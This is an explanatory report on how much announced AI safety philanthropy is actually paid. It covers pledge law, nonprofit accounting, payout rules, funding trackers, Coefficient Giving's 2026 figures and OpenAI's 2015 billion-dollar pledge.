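# AI safety philanthropy: how much of the announced money is paid, and how to judge an announcement

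## What happens between an announcement and a payment

AI safety philanthropy is private giving meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It funds technical research, policy work and training for people to do either. Donors include foundations, AI companies and individuals who made fortunes in technology. The recipients are mostly nonprofits, university groups and individual researchers. Grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars to this work in 2025, and one of them projected in early 2026 that the year's total would pass $1 billion. Since 2015, donors have announced sums from a few million dollars to tens of billions, but recipients have often received very different amounts from those announced.

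AI safety philanthropy here means gifts and grants, including those an AI company makes to outsiders. It excludes the salaries a company pays its own safety staff, because the company directs their work and no outside recipient can confirm that the money arrived. It also excludes investments, on which the investor expects a return, and political donations, which pay for campaigns and fall under separate laws.

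### One sum, followed through

Suppose a donor announces $100 million over five years for AI safety. This announced amount has no fixed legal meaning. It may be a promise, a hope or, if the announcement says "up to", a ceiling. It may also include things other than new cash. If the donor had already budgeted $30 million of the total, and another $20 million is computing credit at the donor's own list price, the new cash comes to $50 million. The credit is an in-kind pledge, which is a promise of computing power, software access or staff time whose money value the giver sets. Additionality is the question of whether the other $80 million is new money or existing spending under a new label. Payment records don't settle it, because they will show the $30 million paid on time even though the donor would have spent it without the announcement.

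An announcement may refer to a pledge, which is a donor's promise to give, made before anyone has approved a particular recipient. The donor can still change their mind, lose the fortune or die. If the fortune is in shares, its value moves with the share price until the donor sells or donates them.

A pledge becomes an approved grant when a funder formally agrees to give a named recipient a stated sum, often over several years. Much of the waiting happens before that agreement, while a grantmaker reads the proposal, investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. During this time, the grantmaker may also ask the applicant to cut part of the budget, shorten the grant period or accept milestones for the second half of the money. If the recipient then misses the milestones, the funder does not pay the second half.

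Disbursement is the point at which the money reaches the recipient. The recipient may still have to return some of it if the grant agreement requires it to give back funds it did not earn. If the donor goes bankrupt, those acting for the creditors may also attempt a clawback, a legal demand that a recipient return money already paid. This happened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. A charity may have already spent the money on salaries by the time it receives such a demand.

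Finally, the recipient has to spend the money, which can also take time. A new research group may need a year to hire. A fund that passes money on to others has to repeat the whole sequence with its own recipients, so a donor can pay it $10 million in full before any researcher receives money.

### Two ratios

Two numbers describe how far an announced sum has travelled:

disbursement ratio = disbursements to date ÷ announced amount

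schedule-adjusted ratio = disbursements to date ÷ (announced amount × years elapsed ÷ years promised)

The denominator of the schedule-adjusted ratio is the amount that would have been paid by a given date if payments were spread evenly over the promised period. Once that period ends, the denominator stays at the full announced amount, so the two ratios are equal.

If the donor has paid $12 million of the $100 million after 18 months, the disbursement ratio is 12 ÷ 100, or 12%. On an even five-year schedule, the donor would have paid $100 million × 1.5 ÷ 5 = $30 million by then, so the schedule-adjusted ratio is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

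The 12% alone makes the donor look worse than the facts warrant, because most of the money is not yet due. A donor paying on an even schedule would have paid only 30% by this date. The schedule-adjusted ratio of 40% accounts for time but assumes even payments, which the donor may never have promised. If the plan was $5 million in the first year, $10 million in the second and the rest as recipients grew, about $10 million was due after 18 months and the donor is ahead. Assuming even payments can also make a donor look too good. A donor who pays $30 million on signing and nothing afterwards has a ratio of 100% at 18 months and 30% at the end of year five. If an announcement gives no period, the schedule-adjusted ratio cannot be calculated. Relabelled money raises both ratios as much as new money does.

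### When a promise binds the donor

In the United States, whether anyone could force the donor to pay the missing $88 million depends largely on state contract law. *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) explains that a court first needs an offer or a promise, and that a statement of intent is not enough. The court then needs a reason to treat the promise as binding, because the donor normally gets nothing in return.

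One such reason is consideration, something given in exchange for the promise. In *American University v. Collings*, a Maryland court found consideration in the condition that a scholarship fund carry the donor's name. A court may also hold that the donor made an offer, which the charity accepted by starting the work. Some courts have reasoned that donors who pledge money to a common project bind one another, but critics call this theory circular and other courts reject it. The remaining reason is promissory estoppel, which applies when the charity acted in reliance on the promise and only enforcement can avoid injustice.

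Judges have often stretched these doctrines in favour of charities. Abely describes an Illinois court that found reliance in little more than the charity's continued operation, because the charity might have cut back had it known the donor would default. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, charitable promises are enforceable even without proof of reliance, but Abely finds that only New Jersey and Iowa have adopted that rule without qualification. California still requires consideration or detrimental reliance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2015). A charity can lose its claim under such a requirement. In *Matter of Estate of Kramer*, the court refused to enforce a pledge for a building because the charity had not begun construction, hired architects or engineers to begin it, or taken on any obligations for the project.

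A charity may also prefer not to enforce a pledge, even when it has a legal claim to the money. In 2016 Duke University filed a claim against the estate of the donor Aubrey McClendon for the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge, then withdrew the claim.

In all these disputes, the donor had promised money to a named charity. A pledge to "AI safety" names no recipient that could have offered something in exchange or hired staff in reliance on it, so it is hard to see who could sue. Some public promises are explicitly not legally binding. The Giving Pledge, a campaign in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, had about 137 signatories by the summer of 2015. It describes the promise as "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract", as quoted by Holland & Knight.

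### What the accounts record

Accountants make a different distinction, between conditional and unconditional promises. PwC's *Conditions on contributions* explains that, under the US standard, a promise is conditional only if the agreement both sets a barrier the recipient must overcome and lets the donor withhold the money, or take it back, if the recipient fails. PwC's example is a foundation that promises an opera company $100,000 if the company raises at least $100,000 elsewhere by the end of its financial year. Neither side records a gift until the company has raised that money. If the foundation advances $50,000 in the meantime, the company records the cash and an equal liability, because it may have to return the money.

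A single gift can be partly unconditional and partly conditional. In another of PwC's examples, a donor agrees to give a hospital $10 million for a new wing, half at signing and half when the building receives its certificate of occupancy. The hospital records the first $5 million at signing and the second only when the certificate arrives. A routine requirement such as filing annual reports is not a barrier, according to the accounting firm Sikich, so it does not make a gift conditional. But if an agreement is unclear about the right of return and is not plainly unconditional, the recipient must treat the gift as conditional.

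Both the donor and the recipient, by contrast, record an unconditional promise when it is made, even if the cash is years away. A funder's reported grant expense therefore doesn't show how much it has paid. A foundation that makes an unconditional five-year grant of $100 million reports the whole expense in the first year, when it may have paid a fifth of the money or less. The recipient may report a smaller figure, because charities discount payments due after more than a year to their present value, as Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Accounting for Promises to Give* explains. At a discount rate of 5%, a charity would record five yearly payments of $20 million as about $87 million, and the $13 million difference would be due only to discounting.

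Charities may not record a mere intention to give, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Revenue recognition at not-for-profits*. If a donor has announced a large gift to a named charity and the gift isn't in the charity's accounts, the likely explanations are that a condition hasn't been met or that the donor never made a firm promise.

### Who has to pay out, and how fast

Donors can also place money in a charitable vehicle, and take the tax deduction, before they choose a final recipient. The type of vehicle determines how long the money may stay there. US law separates public charities, such as schools, museums and food banks, from private foundations, which donors control directly and which mostly fund the work of others. The Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* explains that foundations are treated more strictly to ensure that the funds go to charitable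 use.

The main such restriction is the payout rule. The United States Code's *Title 26* sets the yearly minimum, before some adjustments, at 5% of the market value of a foundation's assets, excluding those it uses directly for its charitable work. A foundation with $1 billion invested therefore has to distribute about $50 million a year. If it pays only the minimum and its investment returns just replace that amount, its payments will take about twenty years to total $1 billion.

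*Taxes on failure to distribute income*, guidance from the US tax authority, the IRS, puts the penalty for breaking the rule at 30% of any shortfall, with a further 100% if the foundation does not make up the difference within 90 days of notice. A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay, and reasonable administrative costs count towards the total, as the IRS explains elsewhere. It can carry an excess forward for five years, and for certain major projects it can set money aside for up to 60 months. The rule does not favour any cause, so a foundation whose founder announced a billion dollars for AI safety can satisfy it with grants to hospitals.

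Public charities generally face no such minimum, although Gravelle, Marples and Sherlock (2020) note an exception for certain supporting organisations. The legal status of a large endowment therefore needs checking before anyone assumes that the 5% minimum applies. One example is the endowment of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI.

A donor to a donor-advised fund gives money irrevocably to an account at a sponsoring charity. The sponsor then has legal control of the money, but it nearly always follows the donor's advice on where to send it, so the donor keeps much of the control a foundation would give. Like other public charities, the sponsor has no deadline for paying the money out. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) adds that a private foundation's gift to such a fund counts towards the foundation's own 5% payout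 requirement, so a foundation could meet the requirement without any working charity receiving money. A transfer into a donor-advised fund should therefore not count as a disbursement in either ratio.

Sponsors of donor-advised funds answer that their funds pay out faster than foundations do, and on average they are right. TaxProf Blog quotes an industry survey for 2024 that found $64.89 billion in grants, $326.45 billion in year-end assets, and a payout rate of 25.3%, calculated by dividing the year's grants by assets at the start of the year. James Andreoni and Ray Madoff argue for dividing instead by all the money available to give, which is year-end assets plus the year's grants, according to a Congressional Research Service summary of their work. Their method gives a 2024 rate of about 16.6%. Both rates are averages, and some accounts pay out nothing. One study of 13,000 accounts found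 that 14% made no grants in four years, though it did not cover the national sponsors that hold most of the money. The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, a bill that would have forced such funds to distribute their money, failed to pass (Greenleaf Trust, 2026).

It is legally unclear whether donors can use a donor-advised fund to pay off a personal pledge, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Working With Donor-Advised Funds*, because the payment could count as a benefit to the donor. A donor who plans to give through such a fund therefore has a legitimate reason to announce an intention rather than make a binding promise.

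### Why the money comes late

Multi-year schedules explain many of the gaps between announced and paid money. A research group cannot sensibly spend five years of funding in one, and a funder may want to see early results before it releases more. But the same schedule lets a donor get credit for the full amount immediately, while the later payments depend on the donor's goodwill after the press has stopped asking about them.

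Illiquid wealth is another common cause. The founder of a private company may own shares worth billions but have little cash until the company arranges a sale of shares or lists on a stock exchange. Waiting for either is reasonable, but a pledge of shares that nobody can yet sell costs the donor nothing when it is made, and if the share price falls, the pledge can lose value without any announcement.

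A shortage of grantmakers, and of applicants ready to use the money, can also slow payment. In March 2026 an insider estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. If they direct $1 billion a year, each handles roughly $17 million to $33 million on average. The same insider reported that at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the field's largest funder, plausible proposals were delayed or rejected because staff had no time to assess them. The insider was urging readers to become grantmakers, and may have described the shortage at its most severe. The shortage of ready applicants is easier to document. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, now takes around 100 people at a time, but it could not have made good use of $20 million at the start. When Coefficient Giving made its first grant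 to what became MATS, $250,000 in 2019, the programme was a side project, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

The shortage of grantmakers is a weaker excuse for larger donors, though. Someone who announces a billion dollars can afford to hire grantmakers, and if the staff is still three people two years later, the delay is the donor's choice. Other gaps between the money announced and the money paid have no innocent explanation. A company may attach conditions that it knows recipients cannot meet, or announce a large round sum with no budget behind it, timed to coincide with a week of bad press or a vote on regulation.

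## Public records and trackers of AI safety funding

Before asking why a donor's money is late, an outsider has to find out how much the donor has paid. No single register records this for AI safety. Outsiders have to rely on tax returns, grant lists that some funders publish, statements by recipients, and trackers that compile these sources. All of these have gaps, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a missing grant was never made or just not recorded.

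### Tax returns

Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file a public annual return, Form 990. A public charity uses an attachment, Schedule I, to list each US organisation it gave more than $5,000 during the year, with the amount and a short description of the purpose. Foreign grants go in Schedule F, which generally gives the region but not the recipient's name, so a grant to a research group in London may appear only as a sum sent to Europe. The charity reports grants to individuals as totals, without names.

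Private foundations file a different version, Form 990-PF, which is better for checking an announcement because it lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved for future payment. Schedule I does not separate the two. A charity fills it in using its own accounting method, so one year's figure may include the full amount of an unconditional promise payable over three years.

The recipient's tax return provides a partial check because it shows total contributions for the year, although the public copy of a charity's return omits donors' names. If a foundation reports paying a small research group $10 million and the group reports income of $3 million for the same period, the discrepancy needs explaining.

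The harder problem is often knowing which organisation's tax return to check. Coefficient Giving explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that it typically recommends grants rather than making them directly. The recommendations go to its donor-advised funds at two sponsoring charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, or to affiliated bodies such as the Good Ventures Foundation. A grant to a research group that Coefficient supports may therefore appear in the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's return, among grants advised by many unrelated donors, with nothing to connect it to Coefficient. Someone who searched only the Good Ventures return would miss it.

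Returns also arrive late. An organisation whose financial year ends in December has until mid-May to file and can extend the deadline to mid-November, so a grant paid in January 2025 may not become public until November 2026. On 1 November 2026, many funders had not yet had to file for 2025, and no return covered the whole of 2026. Individuals who give directly, companies, and most foreign funders file no public return of this kind.

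### What funders and recipients publish

A funder's own database usually lists grants sooner. Coefficient Giving keeps one for each of its funds and, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, publishes the vast majority of its grants there, typically within a few months of the award. It sometimes waits to publish a grant until the recipient has announced it, and it combines some similar grants into one entry. In rare cases it does not publish a grant because publicity could endanger it or make it much less effective.

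An entry in such a database records a decision to give. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, described the contents of its old central database as grants and investments "we have recommended", but it reports that over 99% of the grants it has recommended were eventually approved. Some money may go back to the funder after payment, because the recipient of a restricted grant (one tied to a particular project) has to return whatever it has not used by the end date or ask for an extension.

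Recipients can confirm that a grant exists. In January 2026 the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. It named five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies back. The announcement is useful because FAR.AI has to hire and budget based on this money. But it covers commitments and gives no payment dates or amounts for individual funders, so readers cannot match the $30 million against a particular funder's list or tell how much FAR.AI had received. Adding it to the five funders' own totals would also count the same money twice.

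Sometimes the recipient discloses terms that the funder left out. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation working on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, as Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs, so about a third of the announced amount may never be paid. The base also includes a small budget for regranting, so some of the money may be recorded twice, the second time as grants from Resolution to other researchers.

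### The Bulletin and Trace

Manifund, a platform on which donors fund projects in public, runs two trackers. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a regularly updated digest for people seeking money, looking to donate or hoping to work in grantmaking. The bulletin estimates each funder's annual giving from grant lists, job adverts, blog posts, archived web pages and occasionally private communications, and explains most of the figures in notes. It describes the numbers as a rough summary and often best guesses.

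Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026, is a database of individual grants. Manifund lists more than twenty sources for it, including Form 990 filings, funders' websites, recipients' disclosures and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's site. Programs collect new records from most of these sources. AI assigns most of the cause labels, which Manifund warns may be inaccurate. Where a funder doesn't report its donations, the compilers enter a guess and mark it as an estimate. Itemised grants make up only 9% of the $47 million that Trace attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has several donors.

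According to *Announcing Trace*, Trace covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants at launch. By 1 November 2026 it covered about $3.5 billion, more than 4,900 grants and more than 800 funders. New entries may describe old grants, so the extra $0.7 billion doesn't measure what donors gave in those months. Automated collection also introduces errors. A reader of a similar tracker, *EA Grants Database*, noticed that its smallest grants looked like errors in how the program had read its sources, and the site's creator fixed the problem. Manifund publishes Trace's code and lets anyone download the data, so outsiders can check it for similar errors.

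Trace is better for finding out who paid for a particular project, while the Bulletin's table is easier to use for a view of the whole field. The figures below are in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 | Plan |
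| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Compilers' estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | Plan for "up to" this sum, across several causes |
| Astralis Foundation | UK fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 | Target in a job advert |
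| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 | Main Round recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 | Expected size of the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund with several donors | about 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Compilers' estimate |
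| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, projected over the year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about 10 | One year's share of a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | 6 | 8 | Donations so far, projected over the year |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Compilers' estimate |
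| Total | | about 566 | about 1,852 | |

The columns in the Bulletin's table add up to roughly $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The table omits some funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025.

Double counting through regranting makes both totals somewhat too high. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so that money is probably counted in both rows and would make up about 30% of Manifund's total. In the 2026 column, the $4 million for the Transformative AI Fund appears to include about $2.8 million that the Long-Term Future Fund left for existing applicants. Most of that will pass through Lightcone Commons and be counted again in Lightcone's row. BlueDot's grants may include Coefficient's money, because in 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years.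 These overlaps matter when studying a small funder, but they hardly affect the field's total. Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together account for $68 million of the 2026 column, so removing all four would lower the column's total by less than 4%.

Some rows also include money for other causes. Macroscopic's plan covers all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. An unofficial breakdown of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants attributes about $29 million of the $34 million to AI work, and most of the rest to biosecurity and smaller causes.

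The difference between the two years is harder to interpret than either total. The 2025 column consists mostly of grants that funders have reported, while the five largest rows in the 2026 column, which account for 89% of its money, are all plans, targets or estimates. The 2025 column also has no figure for Astralis, although Astralis says it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. AI safety funding probably did grow a great deal in 2026, but dividing $1.85 billion by $0.57 billion overstates how much growth anyone has confirmed, because most of the 2026 money has not been reported as grants.

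### Coefficient Giving's apparent shortfall

Coefficient, which accounts for more than half of the money expected in 2026, planned to give about $1 billion for catastrophic risks that year. In mid-October, its public list for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund showed 75 grants worth $240.6 million for the year so far, and its list for the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund showed 13 worth $46.3 million. Together that is about $287 million, or 29% of the plan, with more than three-quarters of the year gone, so on these lists alone Coefficient looks far behind.

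Much of the shortfall comes from grants missing from the public database. Manifund found that the database omitted the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is establishing. Adding these three grants raises the total to about $527 million.

The plan also covers more than the lists do. A Coefficient Giving job advert described the $1 billion as covering both AI and biosecurity, and by September Coefficient Giving had made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants that year. If the two lists include none of those grants, the total is about $677 million, which is 68% of the plan instead of 29%, and not far below an even pace for the year.

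By September Coefficient Giving had raised its expectations and said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, in addition to its biosecurity funding. Excluding biosecurity, the grants an outsider can identify come to $527 million. But Coefficient also reported committing $352 million to the AI portfolio in August alone, more than both lists showed for the whole year. Resolution announced its grant in July. If Coefficient counted that grant before August, the grant and the August commitments together exceed $500 million.

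These figures come almost entirely from Coefficient, and only the recipient of the Resolution grant has confirmed its award in detail. The 2025 lists give some reason to believe the rest. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to the same AI portfolio in 2025, and by October 2026 the Navigating Transformative AI list showed $324.3 million for that year, about 92% of that amount. The comparison is inexact because the fund and the portfolio may not cover exactly the same grants. Still, it suggests that the lists grow as Coefficient publishes older awards, and that a list for the current year will always look too short.

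What counts as AI safety can change the total as much as missing grants do. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in giving for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Including security and fieldbuilding raises the 2025 figure to $351 million. The Bulletin adds up both public lists and gets $409 million. A writer could cite any of these as Coefficient's AI safety giving for 2025, and comparing years under different definitions would show growth or decline that never happened.

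All the figures for 2026 are commitments, so none can be used as the amount paid in a disbursement ratio. The Redwood grant runs for two years. Coefficient's staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. If Coefficient pays both grants evenly, it will pay about $58 million of the combined $138 million in the first twelve months. The conditional part of Resolution's grant may be paid even later, or not at all. Coefficient could therefore meet its 2026 commitment target while much of the money remains unpaid until 2027 or later.

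The same distinction may explain why Coefficient's overall totals don't seem to add up. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. About half of that is for global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, according to The Next Web (2026). Adding over $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity would take the total past $2 billion, even before any grants for animal welfare or other causes. The $2 billion may be a round number, or it may count money paid out in 2026 while the AI figure counts multi-year grants in full. Coefficient has not published a breakdown that would show which.

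Coefficient also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it keeps no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. The foundation describes an August 2026 grant as the largest Coefficient has ever made to it. Money invested in an AI company can therefore be recorded later as a gift to a malaria charity. A tracker of AI safety grants should exclude such gifts, but Coefficient's overall totals include them.

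Funders' plans are a poor guide to how much they will give, in either direction. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping create new organisations instead of making larger grants to existing ones. Six months later it expected to nearly triple its AI giving from 2025.

### Totals that change after publication

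The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its recommendations in a single announcement, which makes later changes easier to see. SFF organises grant rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend grants and outside donors pay for them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only outside donor until Moskovitz joined him for the 2026 Main Round.

On 30 September 2026 SFF announced recommendations of $64.58 million for that round and said it expected donors to distribute $65.08 million in connection with it. By 15 October it had lowered the figures to $63.13 million and $63.64 million, having warned on the page that details might change. The $63.13 million covered 115 grants, of which Tallinn was to fund $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Both versions were accurate when SFF published them, so researchers who copied the total two weeks apart could differ by about $1.4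 million.

On 3 October SFF withdrew its support for the researcher John Wentworth, saying that it objected to public statements of his that it learned of after the announcement. Wentworth had already received an earlier, faster award called a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the recommended sum. The September list of 2026 recommendations therefore includes money he won't receive, and the October list omits him, so someone who saw only that list wouldn't know that SFF had ever recommended him for the round.

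Some applications dropped out before publication. In September, the head of the company that runs SFF's process acknowledged that it had not gone ahead with some grants its evaluators had recommended.

SFF's round also shows that a funder's estimate of its own giving can be far too low. SFF estimated $14 million to $28 million for the Main Round and recommended more than twice the upper figure. It estimated $2 million to $4 million for one part of the round, the Freedom Track, which came to $31.22 million.

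Changes to older years are harder to notice because funders add or re-date entries without announcing it. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient's GCR Opportunities list fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. As far as anyone knows, no donor took back the $12 million, and Manifund suspects that Coefficient moved some grants to a different year or category. Someone who had saved the earlier figure might conclude that Coefficient had cancelled grants.

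Reported totals can also rise over time. Longview (2025) said it had directed over $50 million that year. A staff member later put the figure at over $60 million, and an August 2026 job advert gave over $75 million for all causes. The later figures may include grants made at the end of the year, or they may use a different definition of what counts. Longview has not published a list of grants that would show which explanation is right.

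### Missing grants, late awards and a vanished plan

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made mostly small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent organisation, EA Funds, closed it and launched the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds' public database lists 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6 million, but a payout chart in the data behind its website shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The database is therefore missing about 123 grants and $4.9 million. EA Funds said at launch that the database would cover all its "public grants", so some of the missing ones may be private, but it has not said how many.

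Comparing the same two sources helps to distinguish a gap in the records from a real fall in giving. The LTFF gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. For 2025, both sources show 20 grants worth $1,156,340, so the drop was probably real. For 2026 they differ again. The chart showed $1.52 million, while the database showed $0.69 million. Two weeks earlier, in mid-October, the database had shown $0.3 million, about a fifth of the chart's total, because EA Funds had not yet added seven grants from the first quarter.

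A late announcement can also make a funder look inactive. Schmidt Sciences invited applications for three AI safety programmes in 2026, with deadlines on 17 May, 26 May and 9 August. It was due to decide on the first two in the summer and the third in the autumn. By 1 November, with summer over and only weeks of autumn left, it had announced no awards from any of them. Schmidt may have chosen the recipients without naming them. It had also given neither an award date nor a total for an earlier group of 21 projects, which Manifund dated to early 2026 from announcements by two of the recipients' universities. The head of Schmidt's AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, which may have slowed the decisions.

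Schmidt's third programme is also easy to double count. The announced total of up to $10 million covers all the funders combined, including Google DeepMind and the UK government's research agency ARIA. A tracker that credited each funder with $10 million would overstate the funding by tens of millions of dollars.

The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, presents the opposite problem, a plan with no identifiable grants behind it. The fund once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have materialised and that the figure has gone from the fund's website. The Bulletin leaves the fund out of its table. The fund may still have given money, which could be checked in the grant lists in its tax returns, but removing the figure has made it harder to hold the fund to it.

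Longview's target of $200 million for 2026 also disappeared from its website, but an archived copy of the hiring page preserves the wording. A promise is easier to check later if you save the page on the day of the announcement and note the date, the exact sum and any qualifying words such as "up to" or "aim".

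## OpenAI's founding pledge of $1 billion, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit AI research company on 11 December 2015, in an announcement that is still online (OpenAI, 2015). It named nine donors: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit laboratory linked to the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Together they had "committed $1 billion", although OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years".

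OpenAI did not say how much each donor would give, when they would pay, or on what conditions. On the day of the launch, Fortune (2015) was already describing the commitment as money paid, writing of "the $1 billion donated".

According to a history that OpenAI published after Musk sued it (OpenAI, 2024), the $1 billion figure was Musk's idea. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied by email that they needed a "much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

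The pledge was for AI safety only in a broad sense. OpenAI's stated mission included helping the world build safe AI, and it set up a safety team in its first year, but the donations paid for a whole research laboratory.

### What arrived

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects OpenAI's tax returns, which show what the nonprofit received and spent each year. The rounded figures below are in millions of dollars.

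| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| Total | 130.5 | 94.8 | |

Contributions through 2019 came to $130.5 million, a disbursement ratio of 13%. A schedule-adjusted ratio can't be calculated because OpenAI never said over what period the donors would pay. Its phrase "the next few years" referred to its own spending.

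OpenAI reported only another $2.7 million in gifts in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021, which brings the total to the $133.2 million that TechStory gives for the period through 2021. According to OpenAI's 2024 history, Musk donated less than $45 million and others donated more than $90 million. Those figures fit the returns, but they don't give an exact total because one is an upper limit and the other a lower limit.

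Some of the contributions were not cash gifts. Civic Intelligence, a site that publishes charities' tax returns, lists a non-cash gift of $3,784,637 in 2016, which OpenAI valued at "Loan Balance". The gift almost certainly came from Altman, because TechStory reports that he lent OpenAI $3.75 million and then forgave the debt, and the remaining $34,637 equals the interest expense on that year's return. The forgiven loan belongs in the total because OpenAI had received the money. Altman may have offered more, because ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes a $10 million loan from him in OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption. In 2018, OpenAI also received $5.0 million in listed shares and $0.6 million in intellectual property. Form 990 excludes donated services from contributions, so the $130.5 million would not include any free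 computing time from Amazon.

The 13% also overstates what the nine founding donors paid, because it includes other people's money. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, a report from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, lists OpenAI's other major donors. Two of them, Amazon Web Services and Hoffman (through his Aphorism Foundation), were on the 2015 list. Those who were not include the video game executive Gabe Newell, Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation, and Alameda Research, the trading firm of the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. The report also lists Fidelity Charitable, which sponsors donor-advised funds, so its name does not reveal who advised the gift.

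According to TechStory, YC Research, one of the nine, never donated to OpenAI. Its 2017 return, also on Civic Intelligence, shows that it was in no position to donate, since it owed $5.2 million more than it owned. The return lists a single grant, $500,000 to the charity Watsi. OpenAI's public returns do not show whether Thiel, Livingston, Brockman or Infosys gave anything.

### Musk's share

Estimates of Musk's contribution range from $15 million to $100 million. Musk gave the highest figure himself in March 2023, when he tweeted that he had donated "~$100M" (Fortune, 2023). Two months later he put it at $50 million, according to *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023).

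The lowest figure is in the Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*, which reports that journalists could trace only around $15 million to him. That is a minimum, because Musk gave at least some of the money through intermediaries. By one account, his foundation gave $10 million in 2016 to another young charity, which passed $10 million on to OpenAI while the IRS was still processing OpenAI's exemption. The returns support this account, since OpenAI's 2016 contributions, excluding Altman's forgiven loan, come to exactly $10,000,000. YC Org, a charity separate from YC Research, then granted OpenAI another $16.0 million in the 2017 tax year, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*. A search of OpenAI's records for Musk's name would miss any money he gave through such charities.

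The figures from the lawsuit are closer together. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts Musk's donations at about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, just under the $45 million upper limit given in OpenAI's history. Musk gave a lower figure in court. According to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), another report from the trial, he counted his reputation and the name "OpenAI" among his contributions until the judge told him to answer the question. He then said, "In monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

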